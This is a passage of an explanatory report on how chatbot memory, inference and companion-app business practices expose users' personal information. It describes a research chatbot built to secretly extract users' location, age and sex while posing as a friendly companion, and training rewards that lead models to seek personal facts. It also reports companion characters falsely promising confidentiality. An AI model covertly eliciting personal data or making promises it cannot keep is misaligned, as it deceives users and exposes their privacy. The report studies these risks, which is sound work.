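The actual reduction was 21 per 1,000, from 58 in the untouched group to 37. This was 2.3 times the prediction, up from 1.6 times after five sessions. The widening gap is consistent with each mention making later ones more likely. Removing only the explicit mentions prevented 8 first disclosures per 1,000, compared with a prediction of 5. Presuppositions therefore sustained much of the loop even when the assistant never stated a fact about the user or asked for confirmation.

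This is the paper's strongest evidence that the assistant's mentions cause later disclosures, because the researchers randomly chose which attributes to edit. Comparing responses with memory on and off can't establish this by itself, since memory changes many things about a response at once.

### Why correcting or declining can also reveal something

If the assistant wrongly assumes that the woman owns her home, she can say that she rents, and the correct fact goes on record. If she says nothing, the mistake may stay on record. In the simulation, people corrected 31% of the wrong values that the assistant carried forward from earlier sessions. Of those they neither corrected nor refused to discuss, 65% went into the next summary uncorrected, and 46% reappeared in the model's next set of guesses. Leakage counts only correct guesses, so it misses any harm from a record that wrongly describes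 someone as unemployed or uninsured.

The simulated users almost never declined to discuss an attribute in the ordinary runs. They declined more often in runs with the *direct filter*, where they had instructions not to state or confirm any of the 24 attributes and software rejected any message that did.

Refusing to discuss a topic tended to expose people who had something to hide, and it also led the model to wrongly suspect others. People without health insurance declined to discuss insurance in 21% of their reactions to a mention of it, compared with 7% for insured people, so a refusal was a clue that someone was uninsured. The model's next guess was right for 41% of uninsured people after a refusal, compared with 27% when they hadn't refused. For insured people, its accuracy was 71% after a refusal and 90% otherwise. The pattern was the same for citizenship.

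The simulated users chose when to refuse, so these figures show only an association. They also depend on which facts a language model treats as sensitive. Real people might refuse on principle, whatever the answer, which would make their refusals less revealing.

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that users can't leave the loop on their own. This holds for users who, like those in the simulation, can only reply to the assistant. Real users can often delete a saved memory or turn memory off, and the study didn't test either option.

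### Which remedy worked best?

Kaneko and colleagues compared several ways of weakening the loop. In one, they instructed the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised it in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred before.

The others changed what users said or what the software stored. Anonymising software rewrote revealing details, either in the user's messages before the assistant saw them or in the summaries before storage. A *strict filter* rejected messages that stated an attribute, and even those that only narrowed it down. A real product couldn't use this filter, because it checks messages against the person's true profile.

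Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for *coherence* (how well they fitted what the person had said in earlier sessions). The table gives the averages Kaneko and colleagues report for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Responses with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
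| Memory, instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Memory, anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Memory, anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |

The instruction reduced leakage only to the level seen without memory, but it kept nearly all of the improvement in quality. Operators can apply it just by adding a paragraph to the system prompt. Anonymising the messages reduced leakage further but lost almost all the gain in coherence.

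The instruction also named the 24 attributes that the researchers then measured. The name of the son's school isn't on that list, and the study doesn't show whether a more general instruction would protect such facts. A stronger model could also recover more from some of the records. When Kimi K3 read the records from Qwen3.8-27B, leakage was 53% without memory, 62% with memory alone and 58% with the instruction. The 4-point drop with the instruction was not statistically significant.

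The improvement in quality may be smaller than it looks. A response could get the top score for coherence only by using earlier information where it was relevant, which an assistant without memory can hardly do. Helpfulness is a fairer measure because the rater considered only the current session, but the rater was a language model. Its scores correlated at 0.67 with human raters' average scores, and those raters were judging answers to simulated people.

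In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

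When people strongly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% of the same pairs. Kaneko's rater was a different model, but if it had a similar bias, users would lose less by giving up some personalisation than the table suggests. However, the researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, and people judged single answers. They might value memory more over months, when it saves them from explaining their situation again.

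### How far do the results apply to real people?

The simulated users never got embarrassed or bored. Their circumstances also never changed, because the researchers replaced any request that implied a new job, a move or a marriage. In real life, stored facts go out of date, so an assistant with memory would make more wrong assumptions for people to correct.

When Kaneko and colleagues had another model, Mistral Small 4, play the users and write their requests, memory still increased leakage. But the increase was 11 points instead of 6 with Qwen3.8-27B as the assistant, and 8 points instead of 5 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. Since changing the simulated user can nearly double the effect, the simulation is a poor guide to how large the effect is in real people.

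The gap also varied with the type of memory. It was 10 points for both assistants when the software kept a list of facts and updated it, but 6 and 3 points when the assistant received only the five summaries most relevant to the current message. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should ignore what they remember, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across sessions, and describes placing these memories in the system prompt as the current approach. The main simulation worked in much the same way, although a commercial product may not give its model a full summary of every past session.

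The researchers also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions about matters in their own lives. The assistant's memory was on for five sessions, then off for five, and so on. The researchers told participants not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. After each session, a model tried to infer these attributes from all the summaries so far, and the participants marked its guesses.

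The model first guessed 31 attributes correctly after a session with memory on and 7 after a session with memory off. For all eight participants, more of these first correct guesses came after sessions with memory on, which would happen about once in 250 times if memory made no difference. For seven of them, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating. When the assistant mentioned an attribute, they let it pass 80% of the time.

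The pilot suggests that the loop also occurs with real people, not just simulated users. But its eight participants were trying to keep certain facts to themselves, so it can't show how much a chatbot's memory adds to what people reveal when they aren't holding back.

### Could training reward a chatbot for asking?

The assistant in the simulation had no instruction to learn about its users, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training. In *reinforcement learning*, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score rises when the model finds out more about the user, the model could learn to ask for personal information without being told to.

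*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated students. A model played a teacher, and each student preferred one of two ways of learning. After every exchange, a second model estimated how likely the student was to have each preference. In one version, the teacher's reward was the increase in the probability given to the student's actual preference, so a rise from 50% to 80% earned 0.3 points. That teacher learned to ask about the student's preference in its first message, while a version trained without this reward did not.

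When Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher after every exchange for how good its estimate was, instead of how much the estimate had improved, the teacher dragged conversations out because each extra exchange earned more points. A companion app with a similar reward might keep people talking for the same reason.

A teacher has a good reason to ask how a student likes to learn, so asking isn't evidence of harm. The researchers also designed a fitness adviser for simulated people with 20 attributes, only five of which affected the best exercise plan. The adviser had to work out that plan, so a reward based on it would do little to encourage questions about the other 15 attributes.

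*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) used a broader reward. At each turn, the model listed its inferences about a simulated user. It earned points for every match with the user's true profile, whether or not the current request called for that fact, and lost points for mistakes and omissions. A separate reward encouraged replies that suited the profile. The trained model personalised its replies much better than the original. Because the researchers had told the simulated users to reveal themselves gradually, the model may have become better at identifying facts in what they said without learning to ask for more.

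Other researchers have rewarded models for getting information that people hold back. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, trained a system to choose how to question simulated clients in criminal cases, who were reluctant to mention facts that would hurt them. It ended with a more accurate account of the facts than systems with a fixed style of questioning. A lawyer needs those facts to defend a client, but an operator with no duty to defend the person could use the same skill. Wang and colleagues call for privacy safeguards and informed consent in real use.

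A model may not need personal data to learn how to ask for personal facts. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the guessing game 20 Questions, rewarding them for questions that moved them closer to the secret word. They report that the improvement carried over to other tasks, including personalisation.

These experiments show that developers can train a model to seek information about a user by rewarding it for doing so. Whether commercial training does this by accident is conjecture. The most relevant evidence comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model to increase engagement, and in week-long trials with real users, the best versions raised one measure of engagement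 by up to 19.4%. The company selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would reply within ten minutes.

A personal question is an easy way to get a reply, so this signal could favour asking them. Nie and colleagues list measures such as response length, emoji and preachy tone, but not personal questions. Because they were counting emoji, they noticed that some versions used far too many and corrected the problem. They could have missed a similar rise in personal questions, or there may have been none.

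Training on users' reactions can also make a chatbot draw out less personal information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. They became more cheerful, and the most heavily trained version began to end conversations unnecessarily. Shorter conversations give users less chance to reveal personal facts, so we can't assume that training on every measure of satisfaction leads a chatbot to draw out more of them.

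Training could also encourage the assistant to mention facts it has stored about the user. Developers often use a *reward model*, which scores answers during training in place of a person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested one called Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs of answers where people had strong preferences. When the reward model was given the stored memories, it preferred the answer that used them 81.1% of the time, while people preferred that answer 45.0% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores might bring up personal facts more often than its users want, and in Kaneko's simulation those mentions kept the loop going. However, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* didn't train an assistant this way, and the reward model's preference reversed when the researchers hid the memories from it.

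## How much can be inferred from scattered remarks?

Small answers can reveal more together than they do separately. Several facts that are each true of thousands of people can, in combination, describe only a handful of them. Models can also work out facts the person never stated, which researchers call *attribute inference*.

### How ordinary facts narrow the field

A *quasi-identifier* is a fact, such as a birth date or postcode, that doesn't identify anyone alone but can do so in combination with others. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney (2000) estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. Hospital data without names often included all three. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It included the same three facts with each voter's name and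 address, so anyone could match the two. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own AboutMyInfo project, this kind of matching identified the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the difference. How detailed the facts are matters far more than this disagreement. When Golle used the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of people who were unique fell to 0.2%.

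Even when a person's details are unique, identifying them requires a list with names to match against. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test on volunteers who had published their genetic data. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%.

People seldom tell a chatbot their ZIP code and birth date together, but everyday facts can have a similar effect. Here is an illustration with invented frequencies. Suppose the woman on the night shift lives in a city of one million, where 5% of residents work nights, 40% rent their homes, 4% are single mothers and 1% have a seven-year-old son. If these facts are *independent*, meaning that knowing one tells us nothing about the others, the number of people who fit all four is:

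$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.04 \times 0.01 = 8$$

Night work leaves 50,000 people, renting leaves 20,000, single motherhood leaves 800, and the son's age leaves 8.

But these facts are plainly not independent. Only parents have a seven-year-old son, so the share among single mothers must be higher than 1%. If it is 5%, then 40 women fit the description instead of 8. Other connections can reduce the number. Single mothers may avoid night work because nobody else is at home with the child, and if only 2% of the otherwise matching women work nights, the 40 falls to 16. The correct calculation uses each fact's frequency among the people who already fit the earlier ones:

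$$n = N \times P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \cdots$$

$N$ is the population, $n$ is the number of people left, and $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is the share of people with the first fact who also have the second.

Sweeney warns that how common each fact is on its own doesn't generally predict how common the combination is. One Chicago ZIP code consisted mainly of a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65, so an ordinary age such as 40 was almost enough to identify someone there. Golle found that in university towns, many residents can share the same age and sex. A 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code in College Station, Texas, shared hers with 3,744 others.

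A rare fact can also do more to identify someone than several common ones. The woman told the chatbot the name of her son's school, which might have only a few dozen boys of his age. This matters if someone else gets the conversations with people's names removed, or if she has relied on a false name to protect her, though it hardly matters to an operator who already has her email address.

### Working out what nobody said

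Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that a language model could cheaply infer personal facts that people hadn't stated. In one example, someone complained about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

Researchers read 520 Reddit profiles and labelled whichever of eight personal attributes they could infer. GPT-4 then read the same comments, and its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, including 98% of those for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. The researchers estimated that models did this work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

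GPT-4's score of 85.5% covers only the attributes that a human reader had felt fairly certain about, which were 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. The human readers' judgements also served as the correct answers, so the score measures how often the model agreed with a careful reader, who may sometimes have been wrong.

Even after commercial software deleted the places, names, dates and numbers it detected, GPT-4 got the location right about 55% of the time, using clues such as regional slang.

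Staab and colleagues also used GPT-4 to simulate both users and a chatbot that steered conversations towards such clues. The chatbot secretly tried to find out where each user lived, their age and their sex while appearing to be a pleasant companion. The simulated users were told not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 67.9%, though tossing a coin would give about 50%. The main results don't include a comparison with a chatbot that didn't steer the conversation, so we can't tell how much the steering added. Zhan and colleagues later tested malicious chatbots on real people, but they counted what people disclosed, not what a model could infer.

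### From clues to a name

By early 2026, models could identify people from scattered remarks with little human help. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and misidentified 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users were probably easier to find than most anonymous users, since people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide.

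A test on interview transcripts comes closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published transcripts, with some details removed, of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had mentioned past research. Their agent found nine and apparently got two others wrong, although the researchers had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain. A web search would be less likely to find the woman on the night shift, because scientists publish papers about the projects they describe and she leaves no such record.

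How easily people can be identified depends a lot on what they talk about. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, with settings strict enough that 99% of the proposed matches were right. Their system found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method. When matching Reddit users across different film forums, it found only 2.8%.

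Personality seems harder to infer than a job or a home town. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) tested whether models could infer it from real conversations. *AI can predict your personality from chat history study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that 668 ChatGPT users contributed more than 62,000 chats, and that accuracy reached 60% at best. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three models' judgements with questionnaires from 555 interviews and stressed the models' limitations.

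In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied broader conclusions about people's lives. They built software that drew inferences from 18 people's own ChatGPT histories, then had the participants rate 215 of these inferences. For instance, a request for help with a sick-leave email might suggest something about the writer's health and relationship with their manager. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Some inferences of this kind are vague enough that many people would agree with them, so the figure isn't comparable with accuracy on tests of guessing an exact age or income. Still, some inferences surprised participants, including one who said "Oh, my God, it knows" on reading that she might be socially isolated.

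If the assistant writes messages for the user, someone who reads them may also be able to infer things about the user without seeing the record. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by having an assistant with stored memories draft a reply, then asking another model to guess facts about the sender from the reply alone. If the reply asks for a low-salt meal, the second model has to name the likely reason.

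In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, stronger models recovered more from the same summaries. An old record can therefore become more revealing as models improve, even if the user adds nothing to it. A remark that seems safe given what software can infer from it today may not be safe in a few years.

### One conversation about mental health

People looking for emotional support are likely to reveal more than people commenting on a forum. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 emotional support conversations to see how much a model could infer about a person from just one.

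The study used 240 profiles from a national American health survey, each with 21 attributes, divided equally among people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users. Its instructions, which a psychotherapist had reviewed, were to write briefly, treat personal information as private and deflect anything that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profiles. Users averaged about 12 messages per conversation. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three ranked guesses about each attribute.

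To check whether the conversations were realistic, the researchers compared them with HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The model found evidence on an average of 9.0 attributes per simulated conversation and 9.1 per real one, but how often it found evidence on each attribute differed significantly for 17 of the 21. Simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of the real ones, but revealed their age in only 47%, compared with 88%. Their emotions also varied much less from one message to the next than real users' did.

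The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their age, sex and education. HOPE also has no profiles to check guesses against, so it can't confirm the accuracy figures. Its transcripts come from counselling sessions, which may differ from conversations with a chatbot.

On average, the model's first guess was right for 33% of the attributes in a profile, or about seven of 21. The figure rises to 41% if any of its three guesses can be correct. By that looser standard, the model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health from 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six from 108.

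The looser standard is too generous for some of these facts. One of the six is a distress score with only three possible levels, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one. Two others are yes-or-no questions about counselling. The paper also doesn't report how accurate a model would be if it always gave the most common answer. For questions like these, that accuracy could be quite high.

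In the most revealing conversation, 15 attributes were correct under the looser standard. They describe a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who treats patients in a hospital, lives with her child, and has had anxiety and depression. They don't include her name, but they could narrow down who she is, just as the facts about the night-shift worker did.

Longer conversations exposed only slightly more personal information. Length accounted for about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model inferred from the simulated conversations, and 6% for the real ones. These figures compare different people's conversations, so they don't show what happens when one person keeps talking. The study also looked only at single conversations, whereas Kaneko and colleagues found that leakage grew with memory over many sessions.

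Distress made no detectable difference to how much the model recovered. By the looser standard, it recovered 40% of the profile for people with low distress and 41% for those with moderate or serious distress. But this is weak evidence about real people in a crisis, because every simulated user had the same instruction to guard their privacy, and a model playing a distressed person doesn't become less careful out of desperation. Wang and colleagues also point out that the same exposure can harm some people more than others, since some facts carry more stigma.

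### When the inference is wrong

The first guesses in the mental-health study were wrong 23.5% of the time, or about two wrong values per conversation. Low accuracy protects people only if whoever reads the guesses ignores them. A lender who sees a profile wrongly listing someone as unemployed may refuse a loan without checking, and the applicant may never learn why.

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 users have a certain illness, and that a model is right about 90% of the people who have it and 90% of those who don't. It will correctly flag 90 people with the illness and wrongly flag 990 without it. The same problem arises whenever a model looks for something rare.

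Software makes some mistakes because it treats whatever a person types as a fact about that person. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one participant pasted in a job description, and the software took a detail from it as true of the participant. Another asked for something once, and the software inferred a habit. Participants rated about 10% of the inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The study showed people these inferences, but users ordinarily can't see what a system has concluded about them, so they can't object.

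Objecting to a wrong guess doesn't always help. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, when users declined to discuss a wrong guess about them, the software recorded it and guessed it again about as often as when they didn't object.

A correct inference can become wrong with time. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *StreamProfileBench*, had 14 models repeatedly update profiles of real social media users and predict which interests would appear in the users' next posts. A quarter of the options were correct, so random guessing would have found about 25% of the right answers. The best model found 52% and the weakest 25%. The models tended to keep old interests in the profiles after users had lost them. Being wrong about a hobby does little damage, but an assistant could just as easily go on assuming that someone is pregnant after a miscarriage.

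Mistaken inferences can also harm people who never used the chatbot. In the Hacker News test, the agent linked 25 people's posts to the wrong name. If it made the same mistake with a leaked conversation about debt or depression, a stranger could be left trying to prove they didn't write it.

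## What do companion apps ask for, keep and pass on?

How much harm an inference does, right or wrong, depends on who can read the record behind it. Outsiders can find out part of this by installing an app and noting what it asks, reading its terms, and watching which other companies receive data from the user's browser or phone. They can't see what happens on the operator's own servers. But when Character.AI, a large operator, went bankrupt in October 2026, the court case revealed what it held and was prepared to sell.

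### The questions the apps ask

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues tested five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) for an audit they published in May 2026. One researcher used each app on a wiped Android phone, following a script that included creating an account, trying the features and settings, and buying and cancelling a subscription. Two researchers then separately marked every *dark pattern* in the recordings. They defined a dark pattern as a part of the interface that manipulates information or choices for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whether or not the designer meant it to.

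The researchers found 87 cases of hidden, unclear or misleading information and 100 cases of missing or skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny cross for declining. Another 89 cases fitted neither description, and the researchers disagreed more often about those.

| App | Hidden, unclear or misleading information | Missing or skewed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 |
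| Paradot | 18 | 13 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 |

These counts are little help in understanding how apps handle personal information, and the individual examples are more useful. Most of the patterns were meant to sell subscriptions or keep people using the app, and an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern to appear.

Replika opens with a survey about desires and mental health, then uses less direct methods. The app shows the user a "diary" in which the character describes what it did and thought while the user was away. The researchers thought some entries steered the user towards certain subjects and encouraged more personal disclosure. The character confides first without asking the user for anything, much like the chatbots in the experiments on reciprocity.

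Characters in all the apps tended to express openness, vulnerability or longing from the beginning. Replika, Linky and Paradot also gave the relationship a level. Certain user actions raised it, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". The audit doesn't establish whether telling the character something personal raised the level faster than small talk did. All five apps encouraged users to return regularly, for example with daily rewards or messages that expressed worry about their absence. Each return gives the character another chance to ask how the user is doing.

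A few patterns weakened the user's privacy directly. Linky suggested that the user switch off their VPN, a service that hides their internet address. Some default settings made profiles public. Paradot told the user it was creating memories, but when the researcher tried to view them, the app first showed an offer to upgrade. Someone who doesn't pay may therefore be unable to check what such an app has stored about them.

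The researcher sent each character only a few messages, so the audit covers a new user's first hours. It can't show what a character asks in the third month, when the character has a record to draw on.

### What the terms allow

Rauh and colleagues also read the five apps' terms and privacy policies. Linky and Nomi said they could use data for "any purpose". HiWaifu's terms were unclear about whether it shared users' messages with other companies, and Paradot's were unclear about whether users could control tracking. The researchers found it unclear whether operators could train models on the conversations. They considered these problems similar in principle to those that led Italy to fine Replika.

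The operators of all the apps except Replika reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. This matters more for a companion than for most products because a user might tell a character about a divorce in January under one set of terms, and by June the operator could have given itself new rights over that conversation.

A policy describes what an operator allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. A company that claims the right to use data for any purpose may have copied a broad clause from another company's terms. Neither a user nor an auditor who has only the policy to read can tell how the company actually uses the data.

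In an earlier review, from February 2024, the Mozilla Foundation gave its privacy warning label to all 11 romantic chatbots it examined. It concluded that all but one might share or sell personal data, and that only about half gave all users the right to delete theirs. Of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, only Replika was in Mozilla's review, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the industry has improved. The market has also grown, with nearly four times as many active companion apps in July 2025 as in 2024.

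Mozilla also counted trackers, and found 24,354 in one minute of using the app Romantic AI. A *tracker* is code from another company that a website or app includes, usually to measure its audience or its advertising. A large number of trackers is worrying, but we can't tell from the count what information they receive. Researchers have since begun to find out, though mostly for general-purpose assistants.

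### What reaches the trackers

Two studies that appeared in autumn 2026 recorded the data leaving chatbot services. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), which came out ahead of its formal publication date, tested the websites of 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 chatbots for health, law or education between 6 and 20 May 2026. The researchers connected from the eastern United States, kept the default settings and accepted all cookies.

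On the general-purpose sites, the researchers asked about the weather in a city and then, in a new chat, for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. On the health sites, one of the two requests described anxiety symptoms and an interest in medication. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the text of their requests and the titles the chatbots had given the conversations.

Twenty-one of the 42 services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Thirteen general-purpose services sent one or both, so at least eight of the 17 chatbots specialising in health, law or education must have sent titles. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose services also sent the user's email address.

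Bekos and colleagues traced most of this to web page titles, which trackers routinely read. On a news site, the title would reveal only which article someone had opened. But suppose the woman on the night shift asks a chatbot for help replying to her landlord. The chatbot names the conversation "Reply to rent increase" and uses that as the page title, so the tracker collects a summary of her problem. If the tracker's owner already has her email address from the sign-up form, it can link that summary to her.

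The researchers describe this capture as inadvertent. If the operator adds the same code that other websites use, her rent dispute can reach an advertising company without anyone deciding to send it. Over several months, the titles alone could add up to a list of her worries, although the researchers tested short sessions and didn't measure how such a list grows.

The other study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues), covered only nine general assistants but looked at them more closely. The researchers tested all nine websites and the eight Android apps with different cookie choices, subscriptions and privacy settings. They found 44 outside organisations, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent out material from conversations, which could be a title, a prompt,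 a screenshot or the conversation's web address.

Several services let anyone who has the web address of certain conversations open them without logging in. A tracker that received such an address could read the entire conversation.

Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies. Bekos and colleagues accepted everything, so their totals apply to users who do the same. Someone who refuses optional cookies might expose less on some of the same sites, but refusing doesn't affect what the operator itself stores.

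Neither study is a measurement of companion apps. Oliveira and colleagues tested none. Bekos and colleagues counted two character-based services, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, among their general-purpose chatbots, and their overall totals don't separate them. On those two, the title gave the character's name, so it would reveal whom the user was talking to but little about the subject. Sometimes the character is enough to infer the subject, as when it is a therapist. The health group also included a companion mode for emotional support. But neither study included any of the five apps in Rauh's audit, which people mostly use on a phone, where the trackers can be different.

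Both studies recorded data arriving at another company's server, but they couldn't show whether that company stored it, combined it with other information or deleted it. Bekos and colleagues mention class actions accusing OpenAI and Perplexity of passing on conversations through trackers, and those cases may produce evidence from inside the companies.

### How conversations feed advertising

HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat, according to Rauh and colleagues. That alone doesn't show that the user's messages determine which advertisement appears, because a chatbot can show advertisements without using the conversation to choose them.

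Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the advertisements and posts they saw, at first outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation to target advertisements. Advertisers may not need those subjects, since a request for cheap suppers and a question about late school pick-ups could be enough to classify someone as a parent who is short of money.

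Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI also tested advertising in early 2026, in a trial with the advertising company Criteo for US users of the free version of ChatGPT. They see such arrangements as bringing the older web's tracking methods into chatbots.

Advertising gives an operator a reason to value personal facts that don't make the chatbot more helpful. A subscription business also benefits from a character that seems to know the user, but it earns the same monthly fee whether or not it learns her income. If advertisers pay more to reach people whose circumstances they know, an operator that sells ads can earn more by having its chatbot ask an off-task question about income. No published audit has shown a companion app asking a question for that reason.

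### Conversations that got out

Even a company that never sells its users' data can leak it. In October 2025, the security news site Cybernews reported that two companion apps from the same developer, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who found it. The server exposed more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users. The data didn't include names or email addresses, but it did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which could be enough to identify some users when combined with what they had written.

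The breach at Muah.AI, a site for sexual chatbots, exposed users more directly. In October 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had taken a database that linked users' prompts to their email addresses. Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether a breach includes their details, counted 1.9 million addresses. Some users had signed up with addresses that contained their real names.

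In both cases the operator stored the conversations in a form that others could read, so strong passwords would not have protected the users.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Many people treated Character.AI's characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. The company had never earned enough to cover the platform's running costs, and had large legal bills from lawsuits over harm to children. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts, often by selling what it owns.

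Character.AI's most sensitive data was its record of users' conversations. Two days after its bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general from states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale should protect this record. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles among the data they were worried about. Some of the users were children. The company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, but it still had their earlier conversations.

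The attorneys general say there are more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). A court filing by the Justice Department put active monthly users at 12 million worldwide, so at least nine million of the American accounts must have been inactive in a typical month. Someone who confided in a character for a few weeks in 2023 and then lost interest could still be in the record.

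Besides conversations, the proposed sale also covered account information, internet addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which reports a statement by California's attorney general. Each conversation was linked to a user's profile. The risk scores were the company's own conclusions about users, who had probably never seen them.

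### What the characters promised

The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, objected on 27 October. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office's filing compared the company's privacy policy with what a chatbot told users who asked whether their conversations were private. The chatbot's answer included "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The policy, which the office called "ambiguous", suggested that the company could sell at least some users' conversations.

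A character that presented itself as a therapist had made a similar promise to consumer groups' testers: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes this line from the attorneys general's first filing.

A character can't keep a promise of confidentiality, because the model that writes its replies has no control over the operator's database. The model may generate the promise only because a therapist would say something similar. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the reciprocal chatbots promised confidentiality because the researchers had instructed them to. A user can't tell which of these reasons explains the promise, and may confide just as much either way.

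According to California's attorney general, the company also told users in its written policy that it did not sell personal information. The company argued in court that the same policy already permitted it to transfer their data. Both claims could be technically correct, since privacy policies often distinguish between selling data separately and passing it on with the whole business. Few people would expect that distinction when a character has just told them that it will ask before sharing anything.

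The policy may also have changed since many users accepted it. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the U.S. Trustee asked the company to set out earlier versions and explain how it had told users about changes. If someone used the platform for three years, different promises could apply to different parts of that relationship.

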